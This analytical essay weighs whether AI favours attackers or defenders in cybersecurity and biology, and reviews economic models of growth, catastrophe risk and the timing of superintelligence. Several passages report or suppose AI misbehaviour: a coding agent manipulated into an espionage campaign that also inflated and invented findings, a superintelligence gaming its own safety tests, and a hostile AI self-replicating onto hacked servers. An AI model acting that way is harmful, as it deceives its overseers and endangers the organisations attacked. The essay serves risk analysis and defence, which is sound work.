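Buterin gave a better example in the same conversation when he said that fixing cybersecurity would undermine every scenario in which a superintelligent AI takes over by hacking. A strong defence in one field can make up for a weak defence in another if the attacker must succeed in both, but it helps much less if success in either is enough. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success in computing and an independent 10% chance in biology. If the plan requires both, it has a 1% chance of working, and cutting the chance in computing to 1% reduces this to 0.1%. If either is enough, the plan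 has a 19% chance of working, and the same improvement only reduces this to 10.9%.

An AI that had to hack a laboratory's computers before it could make a virus would have to succeed at both, so good computer security would help a great deal. A trained biologist with his own laboratory would only have to make the virus. Wei Dai's argument therefore holds for attackers who can go straight to the field with the weakest defences, and Buterin's for attackers who can't. Buterin also conceded that even if advanced technology ends up favouring defence, the transition could be difficult.

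### How to tell which side is gaining

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes that people use "offence-defence balance" to mean several things, including spending, damage and difficulty. Lohn doubts that it is very useful to ask which side the balance favours, since the aim is to push it towards defence either way. That holds for a technology that helps only defenders, but a developer deciding whether to release one that helps both sides, such as a better tool for finding flaws, needs to know which half of the curve the field is on.

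In software, researchers could estimate whether defence keeps pace with attack from how often separate teams find the same flaws. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking some and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If two teams each find 50 flaws and 25 are the same, the program probably has about 100 flaws and each team has found half. If only five are the same, the program probably has about 500 and each team has found a tenth. Better tools for everyone would then help attackers at first. If both teams use the same tools, they will tend to miss the same flaws, so the method will make the program look safer than it is.

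A 2017 study by the research organisation RAND suggested that other people rarely rediscover a given software flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered it the best study on the question that they knew of, but not conclusive. If it was right, most software was then at the stage where more searching for flaws helps attackers.

Researchers would also need to know whether defenders remove flaws faster than programmers add them. One sign would be that equally skilled testers, given the same time, find fewer flaws in each new version. Researchers could also compare how long attackers take to exploit a newly announced flaw with how long most users take to install the patch. Averages could mislead here, since an attacker will look for the slowest users. Total losses from hacking mean little unless compared with the value of what people do online, which has grown enormously.

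Biological attacks are too rare for counting them to show whether defence is keeping pace. Fifty years without a catastrophic engineered pandemic would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a yearly chance of almost 6%. Researchers can instead measure the defences directly, for example by testing how much air filters reduce infections in real buildings, or by timing how long laboratories take to produce a vaccine against an unfamiliar but harmless virus.

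## Does faster progress lower or raise the total risk of catastrophe?

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, better tools on both sides help attackers at first and defenders later. If this is right, slow progress prolongs the dangerous period in the middle, so an optimist can argue that faster progress makes people safer. Several economists and philosophers have turned this argument into models precise enough to check.

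### Two kinds of risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished the risk of being in a dangerous condition from the risk of leaving it. A "state risk" grows over time. For example, the longer countries keep nuclear missiles on alert, the more likely someone is to eventually fire them. A "step risk", which most later writers call a transition risk, comes from a single change, such as switching on the first superintelligent AI. Taking longer to reach that change does not increase the risk.

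Suppose the state risk is 0.1% a year, and that superintelligence will end it if the transition goes well. The total state risk is then about 9.5% over 100 years and 4.9% over 50. If the transition risk is 10% after 100 careful years and 15% after 50 hurried ones, humanity's chance of survival is about 81% either way. In this example, moving faster improves the chance of survival only if it adds less than about 4.4 percentage points to the transition risk. If the state risk were 0.01% a year, that limit would be just under half a point.

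In 2014, Bostrom thought the state risks of a world without advanced AI were low compared with the step risk from AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, from an online reading group on his book, this was a big reason why he considered fast progress in computer hardware undesirable.

### Growing out of danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, view faster progress more favourably. They start with the hazard rate, the chance per year of an existential catastrophe. If we plot it over time, the area under the curve, X, is the cumulative risk, and humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−X). An area of 0.1 means about a 90% chance of survival, and an area of 1 means about 37%.

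Suppose the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. If the rate never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will happen eventually, however fast progress is. If it falls fast enough that its sum over time is finite, faster progress reduces the total risk because the world spends less time at each dangerous level. Stopping progress for good is the worst choice, because the hazard rate then never falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

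This argument gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. For that, they turn to wealth. In their main model the hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology and δ̄ is a constant. The variable x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. They give up the rest for safety, by banning risky methods of production or by paying for things like pandemic detection. Better technology raises the hazard, and giving up consumption lowers it.

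Richer people give up more to stay alive because another purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ = 2 and life is barely worth living at a consumption level of C = 1, a person who consumes C a year values an extra year of life at C − 1 times her annual consumption. That is one year's consumption if C = 2 and nine years' consumption if C = 10.

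The hazard rate therefore rises while people are too poor to spend much on safety, and later falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", with the same shape as the pollution curves that Grossman and Krueger found. If their illustration is read as starting in 1949, the hazard rate in it is now about 0.1% a year and peaks around 2049, and humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65%.

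A sudden ten-year leap in technology today would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. Most of the risk comes after the peak, because with these numbers the hazard rate eventually falls by just 0.4% a year, taking over 170 years to halve. If the leap carried a one-off risk of more than about 1.1%, it would do more harm than good. Many people who want to slow AI think the risk from the transition to AI is well above that.

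### When growth does not rescue people

The model's result holds only if safety spending reduces risk strongly enough. Suppose technology doubles and people put the whole gain into safety, so that consumption stays the same and x halves. The hazard rate halves if α = 1 and β = 2, but it doubles if α = 2 and β = 1, and in that case no amount of growth helps. In his original 2020 paper, Aschenbrenner similarly found that a catastrophe may be impossible to avert if larger economies are much more dangerous and research quickly becomes less productive.

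Survival also requires γ to be above 1. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate still falls, but only in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, so the cumulative hazard grows without limit. If γ is below 1, extra consumption stays so attractive that the hazard rate never approaches zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite evidence that γ is above 1, but it comes from how people save and work. It's a stretch to infer from this how much governments will eventually spend to prevent extinction.

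The argument depends most on the assumption that governments choose x well. Their policy has to balance the cost of safety against the value of survival, though it doesn't have to give special weight to the distant future. In an online discussion of the original paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that the fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. This is a strong objection, since some of the richest countries built the largest nuclear arsenals. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises another possibility, that an AI's values become fixed before people realise how large the risk is, in which case people may never reduce it.

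The main model also assumes that spending on safety takes effect immediately, with no delay for research or deployment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner drop this assumption in a separate example, where technology speeds up while safety improves on a fixed timetable, in proportion to 1/(1 + t)². Suppose the hazard rate starts at 1% a year. If technology grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + t, humanity has a 98% chance of surviving forever. If it grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, the chance of survival is 83% after 100 years and 14% after 10,000, and it eventually falls to zero because protections arrive too late for the faster-growing technology.

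Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider transition risk, which comes from developing a technology rather than from having it, as with draws from Bostrom's urn. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. If ζ = 1, going twice as fast doubles the yearly risk but halves the time, so the total stays the same. If ζ = 2, the yearly risk quadruples and the total doubles. Good policy can make speed safer than this, mainly when one precaution covers many experiments. Monitoring sewage for new diseases covers many experiments in this way, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous.

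In the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". The reason, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), is that some growth is safer than none as long as there is any state risk. This is a good argument against stopping technological growth for ever, but the safest rate could still be lower than the present one.

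The result is also about speeding up all technology equally, whereas the current dispute is about one technology. A post on the paper, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, suggests that the argument probably fails if the peak in risk ahead is high enough, as it might be with AI. It also points out that people could lower the peak without slowing growth by spending a larger share of their resources on safety.

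Optimists have used the model nonetheless. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, presents it under the heading "Why faster may be safer" and calls acceleration the solution to AI risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technology. They mention Andreessen's manifesto and say that if he thinks people should never sacrifice much for safety, their paper gives no reason to agree. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because it leads to severe regulation sooner, so someone who relies on the model can't consistently oppose that regulation when it comes.

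### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones assumes that AI brings both growth and a risk of extinction, and works out when a society should stop using it. In his main example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone.

Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. One more year of AI adds 10% to consumption and carries a 1% chance of extinction, so it is worth having as long as v is below ten. Jones starts with v at about six. With γ = 1, v reaches ten only after consumption has grown about 55-fold, which takes 40 years and brings the total risk of extinction to 33%. With γ = 2, v reaches ten once consumption has grown by 57%, so the society stops using AI after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%.

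Jones (2025) gives a one-off version of the choice in slides for a talk. With γ = 1, people should still accept a 33% risk for the faster growth, but with γ = 2 or 3 they should accept at most 2%. He remarks that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, and wonders whether entrepreneurs are not very averse to risk.

The acceptable risk is much higher if AI would lengthen lives, because extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra consumption does. Jones finds that even people with γ = 3 should accept a risk of about 25% if AI would halve death rates. A rough calculation gives the same figure. Suppose people discount the future by 1% a year and have a 1% chance of dying each year. The discounted value of their remaining lives is 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years. Halving the death rate raises it to 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67 years, so they break even if the chance of immediate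 death is 25%.

Jones argues that each person dies either of cancer or of AI, so only the total risk matters. That is true for each person who dies, but it leaves out the future generations who would never be born if humanity went extinct.

*The AI Dilemma* assumes a fixed yearly risk that nobody is working to reduce, so it cannot represent a safety technology that arrives too late. Its society can only carry on or stop. In Houlden's 2024 extension of the model, people can use a pause to make AI safer. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his table of pauses. The corrected version showed that pausing was the best choice in some cases that the original missed.

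Jones later considered spending on safety in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its national income during the Covid pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's income per head. If that risk is spread over two decades, avoiding it could justify spending 5% of national income every year. In most of the scenarios he considered, Jones found that spending at least 1% of national income, or about $300 billion a year in the United States, was justified even when he gave no weight to future generations.

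How much to spend on safety depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk. If it would remove only a tenth of the risk, it is worth only a tenth as much as if it removed all of it, and it is worth nothing if the safeguard comes too late. Gilson (2026) reports that the dangers Jones has in mind are an AI-engineered virus in the wrong hands and an AI that wipes out humanity, perhaps without malice. More money could buy air filters against the virus fairly quickly, but it is much less clear that it could buy a way to align superintelligence by a given date.

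### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a heart patient, who may die during it but will certainly die before long without it. He thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills people, including ageing. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which opponents of superintelligence often use.

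Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing and they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Building superintelligence immediately would then raise their life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is about 40. The 97% figure depends almost entirely on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

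Bostrom doesn't conclude that people should accept a 97% risk, because they may be able to reduce it by waiting. In his basic timing model, safety research cuts the risk by a constant percentage each year while people go on dying of other causes. They should launch when the risk from AI has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety improves. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the launch point is a risk of 19%. At that point another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but the deaths during that year would cost just as much. Someone who starts with a 20% risk should therefore wait only eight months.

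Most people would be horrified by a plan to launch at a 19% risk of extinction. Bostrom's formula allows it because he counts only people who are already alive. In an opening note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that other important factors must be considered before anyone can say which timeline is best overall. A defender could add that governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. But many parents would refuse to risk their children's lives for a cure, even if they would risk their own.

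Changing what the model counts shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose the only aim is for humanity to survive, and let s be the yearly state risk from everything except AI. Ordinary deaths then no longer count, and the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to s/(s + r). With a state risk of 0.1% a year, as in the example at the start, that threshold is 0.9%. The table shows how long people should wait if safety research cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year. The first column of waiting times is Bostrom's.

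| Risk from AI if launched now | Only people now alive count | Only human survival counts, state risk 0.1% a year | Only human survival counts, state risk 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | 16 years | No wait |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years | 8 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 38 years | 17 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 42 years | 21 years |

Developing superintelligence quickly can make sense even for someone who cares only about human survival, but only if the world without it is already very dangerous. At a state risk of 1% a year, humanity would probably not survive a century. Bostrom expects state risk to grow as other powerful technologies appear, though he doesn't estimate how fast.

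The best length of wait also depends on how fast safety research progresses. Waiting achieves little if progress is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small. Long waits are best when the initial risk is high and the speed of progress is in between. The old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, because they are less likely to live long enough to benefit from a later one. A cure for ageing that didn't need superintelligence would make it reasonable to wait much longer, perhaps 50 years, but Bostrom doesn't say how likely such a cure is.

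### When to wait

Bostrom's models come closer than the others to representing a safety technology that arrives too late, since people can launch a system before the safety research is finished and then face whatever risk remains. In the more detailed versions, safety research is moderately productive until developers have a system that is ready to launch. It then speeds up for a year or so, because researchers can study the actual system, and slows down again once they have solved the easier problems. The best plan is often to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before launching it, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a similar lesson from the paper in *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026), writing that pausing might make sense at the very end but is risky.

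The plan depends on that late burst of progress and on the system being safe to study before its launch. Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that it is safe to study, and the Hugging Face attack makes this doubtful. One of Bostrom's models includes safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. A system with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe would fail four tests in five, so developers would soon learn to wait. But a superintelligent system that understood the tests might pass all of them.

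Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to secret military projects, or a temporary ban might become permanent. If computer hardware kept improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively when it ended. He thinks many of these problems would be avoided if the leading company used its lead to take extra precautions, but he estimates that the current lead is only a few months.

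Slowing down is also hard when resources are growing quickly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula for how long a milestone is delayed if developers devote a smaller share of their resources to reaching it. If those resources quadruple every year and progress is proportional to them, halving the share delays a milestone that was three years away by only about six months. That is nearly enough for the eight-month wait in the table, but a 29-year wait would require almost everyone to stop.

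## Is AI helping defenders more than attackers in computing and biology?

Slowing AI down would give people more time to build defences, but today's AI is already helping both attackers and defenders. In computing, evidence of this now comes from real attacks and repairs, while in biology there is much less evidence and most of it comes from tests. Defenders in both fields have deployed much less than they could.

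### Machines that repair software

The best test of automatic defence so far is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest held by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Seven teams built systems that searched open-source programs (whose code anyone can read and reuse) for flaws and wrote patches without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws across 54 million lines of code. The systems found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11 of those. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

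The average patch took 45 minutes. DARPA reports a cost of about $152 per task, where a task could be patching a flaw, proving that one existed, or assessing a bug report. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the total spending at $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that the teams patched. A single system would probably cost less, because the seven teams often worked on the same flaws. Companies sometimes pay outsiders far more than $8,300 just for reporting a serious flaw.

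In July 2025, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in the database program SQLite that only attackers had known about, and SQLite's developers patched it before anyone exploited it.

After the contest, DARPA paid the teams to look for flaws in important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux. The teams had much less success with the companies that run critical infrastructure. Theori, which came third in the contest, had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some operators didn't understand how the system would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were good enough, and others couldn't get permission.

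### More flaws than people can fix

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company considered it too dangerous to release publicly. Anthropic instead gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software and open-source projects. In June it invited about 150 more, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). This is an example of differential technology development, because defenders got the tool before most attackers could.

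Within weeks, finding flaws was no longer the hard part. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) identified checking, reporting and patching them as the new limit on progress. The company's public count for open-source software, which also includes flaws found by its other models, shows how few get all the way through:

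| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without a review | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

These figures from Anthropic (2026) imply that maintainers (the people who look after a project's code) had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, up from 6% (97 of 1,596) in May. Over the same period, the number of unpatched reports tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. At the average pace since May, maintainers would need almost four years to deal with the reports they already have. The real backlog is smaller, because some reports will turn out to be wrong or too minor to fix.

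The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is harsher and counts only 217 fixes. That count comes from the entries that Anthropic had made public, which cover less than a fifth of its findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the public record also leaves out fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. The programme has therefore fixed more flaws than the public record shows, but outsiders can't tell how many more.

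People also disagree about how many of the reports are useful. The outside firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic service and rated six others as minor. The two figures don't contradict each other, because that service leaves the checking to maintainers, but they suggest that the outside review is worthwhile.

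A wrong report can take an expert as long to investigate as a correct one. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* reports that OpenSSL, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to receive about nine reports and enquiries a month and now receives as many as 70. Of just over 400 vulnerability reports in a year, only 43 led to a published flaw. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that Google stopped accepting submissions to its reward scheme for open-source flaws on 1 October 2026 because too many were invalid or irrelevant. As with Philadelphia's burglar alarms, an easy way of raising the alarm has used up the time of the people who have to respond.

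Defenders can also lose their tools suddenly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its strongest models. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Customers abroad did not get the more widely used model back until 1 July. An attacker who had downloaded an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own computers, could have kept using it.

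### What attackers have gained

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the first publicly known espionage campaign in which AI did most of the hacking, and blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers got the company's coding agent to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive testing. By Anthropic's estimate, the agent then did 80–90% of the tactical work against about 30 organisations. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. The agent also exaggerated its findings and invented some, so the hackers had to check its work. They used mostly ordinary open-source tools, but the agent let a few people attempt more at once than before.

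Tests suggest that AI is quickly getting better at cyberattacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that, over 18 months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. No public model could finish the attack. A full attempt cost about £65.

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and its American counterpart published results from a test in which models attacked a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest American models completed it six or seven times in ten. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, completed it once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting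 the attack. AISI had switched off the American models' safeguards for the test, so an ordinary user could not expect the same help from them.

AISI also estimates the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete on its own, measured by the time a human expert would need. In December 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months, and by May 2026 it had revised the doubling time to between four and five months. If a model can do a one-hour task now, the slower rate implies that a year later AI could do tasks of nearly three hours, and the faster rate implies more than six.

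These results don't measure how often real attacks would succeed. AISI's simulated network has weak defences, and the National Cyber Security Centre found that current models are fairly easy to detect. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the AI campaigns seen so far have relied on familiar weaknesses, such as missing patches and default passwords.

The increase in published software flaws has not led to a matching increase in attacks either. A Times Leader editorial, *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*, cites a Google report that monthly disclosures roughly doubled in the first half of 2026, while hackers exploited only about 0.2% of the flaws. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 of the flaws listed in the main public catalogue, and knows of attacks using only two of them. That is encouraging, though attackers can do enormous damage with a single flaw if enough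 people leave it unpatched.

### Why slow organisations may lose

The WannaCry attack of 2017 used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for which Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. It locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. Murphy and Stone use it as an example of what happens to organisations that patch slowly.

Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, did even worse that year. It learned of a serious flaw in March and patched most of its systems within days, but missed an old web application. Hackers got in through it in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. The company took 76 days to notice. Auditors had told Equifax years earlier to keep a proper inventory of its equipment and automate its patching, but it hadn't.

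A patch can also help an attacker, who can compare the old code with the new to see what was wrong. This used to take skill and time. Murphy and Stone report that one of them used an AI model from 2024, together with published descriptions and code, to exploit several serious flaws within hours. The more flaws defenders patch, the more clues they give attackers. A company that installs the patches promptly becomes safer, but one that ignores them may become less safe than if nobody had found the flaws.

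Attackers were speeding up before AI could do much of this work. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found that the average time between a patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to five days in 2023. AI can't explain most of that fall. More recently, TechRadar quoted an IBM executive, Jamie Thomas, as saying that the time needed to exploit a flaw has shrunk from days to as little as 29 minutes, but she may have been thinking of a different measure. The security company CrowdStrike has published 29 minutes as the average time criminals take to move from the first computer they break into to another one. Thomas also said that attacks now often begin before there is a patch, and installing patches faster can't prevent those attacks.

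Most organisations take far longer than five days. At many of them, 30 to 60 days is normal even for critical flaws, according to the editorial. An American health official said that health care takes 491 days on average to patch a flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. A tool that writes the patch in 45 minutes instead of a month does little to shorten these delays.

AI could also help organisations that are slow to fix flaws. It can keep an inventory of a company's machines and work out which ones a new flaw affects, which might have prevented the Equifax breach. Customers of large software companies also benefit when those companies find flaws earlier, if the updates install automatically. But Murphy and Stone expect many organisations to invest only after an attack. If many are attacked at once, there won't be enough security experts to help them all, and rebuilding old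 systems can take years.

They also argued in 2025 that writing patches was not the main obstacle, since software makers met one Google team's deadline for fixing about 97% of the previously unknown flaws it reported. The backlog in open-source projects suggests that this is no longer true everywhere. AI probably helps large technology companies more than it helps their attackers, at least for now, but it probably helps attackers more when the target is a small water company or an underfunded hospital.

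### Can AI help a novice make a biological weapon?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts, also leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in computing. It reports that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models might help novices make biological weapons.

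One reason for that worry was that AI models were doing very well on written tests. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% on practical questions about laboratory work with viruses, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions chosen to match their specialities. But a person can know what to do in a laboratory without being able to do it.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices do the kind of laboratory work involved in making a virus. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the help of AI models or with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.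 A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

This is the best evidence available, and it counts against the idea that AI models of mid-2025 could turn a beginner into a competent virologist. It is much weaker evidence that they made no difference, because the two percentages represent only four people out of 77 and five out of 76. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points in favour of the internet group to six in favour of the AI group, so the models might have almost doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it.

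We also can't tell from the trial what newer models would do. AISI's results in computing show how much can change in a year, although skill with software may not carry over to laboratory work. The participants were beginners with a few weeks to learn. Someone with a biology degree would already have the practical skills they lacked, and might gain more from advice on the difficult steps. As of autumn 2026, nobody had published a similar trial with that year's models.

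### Biological defences on paper and in use

AI helps defenders in biology mainly with research. In August 2025, for example, scientists at MIT reported that they had used AI to design two compounds that killed drug-resistant bacteria in mice. It will take years to find out whether the compounds are safe and effective in people. Most defences that would matter in a pandemic depend much less on AI, and the main difficulty is that few people have them.

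Many companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences. The industry's main consortium, whose members promise to do this, estimates that they have about 80% of the world's capacity. But in most countries no law requires the checks, and they can fail. In an FBI-approved test, researchers sent 38 suppliers disguised orders for pieces of a dangerous virus, and 36 filled them. In May 2025 President Trump gave officials 90 days to strengthen the American rules, which cover federally funded research, but the deadline passed without new rules.

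In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI could also redesign harmful proteins so that the software behind these checks missed many of them. Before publishing, the team told the suppliers and helped write a patch, which caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Defenders found this weakness before any known attacker did, much as Glasswing's partners hope to do with software. But the patch helps only if suppliers use it, and some suppliers don't check orders at all.

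Metagenomic monitoring means reading all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, which can reveal a virus nobody was looking for. It could therefore give much earlier warning of an outbreak. If infections double every five days, raising the alarm 15 days earlier means responding to an eighth as many infections. The main American sewage programme has more than 1,000 sites, but it mostly looks for known diseases. Researchers read all the genetic material at only a few dozen sites. In late 2024, the British government announced plans to extend a similar scheme for hospital patients from one London trust to up to 30 sites.

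Cleaning the air doesn't depend on early warning, but a government survey in early 2022, two years into the Covid pandemic, found that only 28% of American state schools were using high-efficiency air filters in classrooms. Far more schools opened doors and windows because it cost nothing. Schools then had a strong reason to install filters, and money from Congress to pay for them, so it seems unlikely that many more will install them against a future virus.

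Researchers can deploy a vaccine very quickly if the work has been done in advance. In early 2025, researchers in Uganda began vaccinating people in a trial four days after the government declared an Ebola outbreak, because they already had doses of an experimental vaccine. An international coalition aims to have vaccines for unfamiliar viruses ready in 100 days, compared with about 11 months for Covid. But in August 2025 the American government cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that manufacturers can adapt fastest. AI may shorten the design stage, but for Covid that stage took only days, while testing and manufacturing took most of the year.

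### How the two fields compare

| Condition | Computing | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Does a fix exist? | Usually, once someone has found the flaw | Filters, masks and order checks exist; a vaccine against a new virus does not |
| Is it found in time? | More often than before, but attackers can exploit a new patch within days or hours | General protections are ready now; a new vaccine could take most of a year |
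| Is it put to use? | Quickly by large companies, slowly by hospitals and utilities | Rarely, except for order checks at large suppliers |
| Does it do less harm than it prevents? | Yes for those who install patches; perhaps not for those who don't | Almost certainly for filters and monitoring; less clear for AI tools that design proteins |

In computing, comparing how quickly attackers exploit flaws with how quickly users install patches would settle much of the question. For each serious flaw, someone would need to publish when the patch was released, when the first attack occurred, and when 90% of users had installed the patch. Regular surveys of break-ins at hospitals, schools and small firms would show whether the benefits reach organisations that patch slowly. AISI could also give the attackers and defenders in its simulated network equally capable AI and the same budget, and test whether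 a defended network holds out longer as the models improve.

In biology, researchers would need to repeat the trial with current models and about 640 participants, more than four times as many as in 2025. That would give them an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate. Testing a separate group with some laboratory training would show whether AI helps people who already have the basic skills.

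To test the defences, researchers could send harmless orders to DNA suppliers every year and publish the share that screening fails to catch. They could also add a harmless genetic marker to a city's sewage without telling the monitoring laboratory, and measure how long the laboratory takes to detect it. For vaccines, they could compare how long development takes with and without AI.

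## Can intelligent machines protect people from other intelligent machines?

When AI tools find software flaws or design drugs, people still decide what to do with the results. Against a hostile superintelligence, people might be too slow to make useful decisions. An optimist can reply that the defenders will have superintelligent AI too.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a 2023 interview with The Hub that bad people with powerful AI will face good people with more powerful AI, because good people are more numerous and better funded. He pointed out that social media companies already rely on AI to take down terrorist propaganda.

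This is a reasonable argument about bad people, but it doesn't apply to AI that disobeys its owners, because good people's numbers and money help only if their own AI does what they want. LeCun thinks it will, because engineers will build machines with no desire to dominate and make them safe by patient work, as they did with jet engines. But in the same interview he called systems like ChatGPT "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that they would disappear within five years. He had a safer design in mind, but nobody had built it. Three years later, the leading companies still build their systems around language models, so anyone who applies LeCun's argument to today's AI needs another reason to trust those systems.

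### What a friendly AI would need

Good AI can defeat bad AI only if at least one capable system is trustworthy and people know which one it is. Identifying a trustworthy system is already difficult. After security incidents involving its own models, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not detected misalignment so severe.

The trustworthy system also has to be close enough in ability to the dangerous ones to stop them. It has to be independent of them, so that it isn't affected by the mistake that made them dangerous and won't join them. People also have to give it the means to act, such as access to computer networks or laboratories. Giving it that access would be disastrous if they had trusted the wrong system.

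The law may limit how an AI can protect people from a hostile one. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) describes a defending AI whose owners are liable for what it does. A hostile AI could copy itself onto hacked servers and hire people with stolen money, while the defender would have to obey the law. A security company's AI could do little outside its clients' machines. A police AI could act only after another system had broken the law, and only in its own country. A military AI that acted abroad might start a war.

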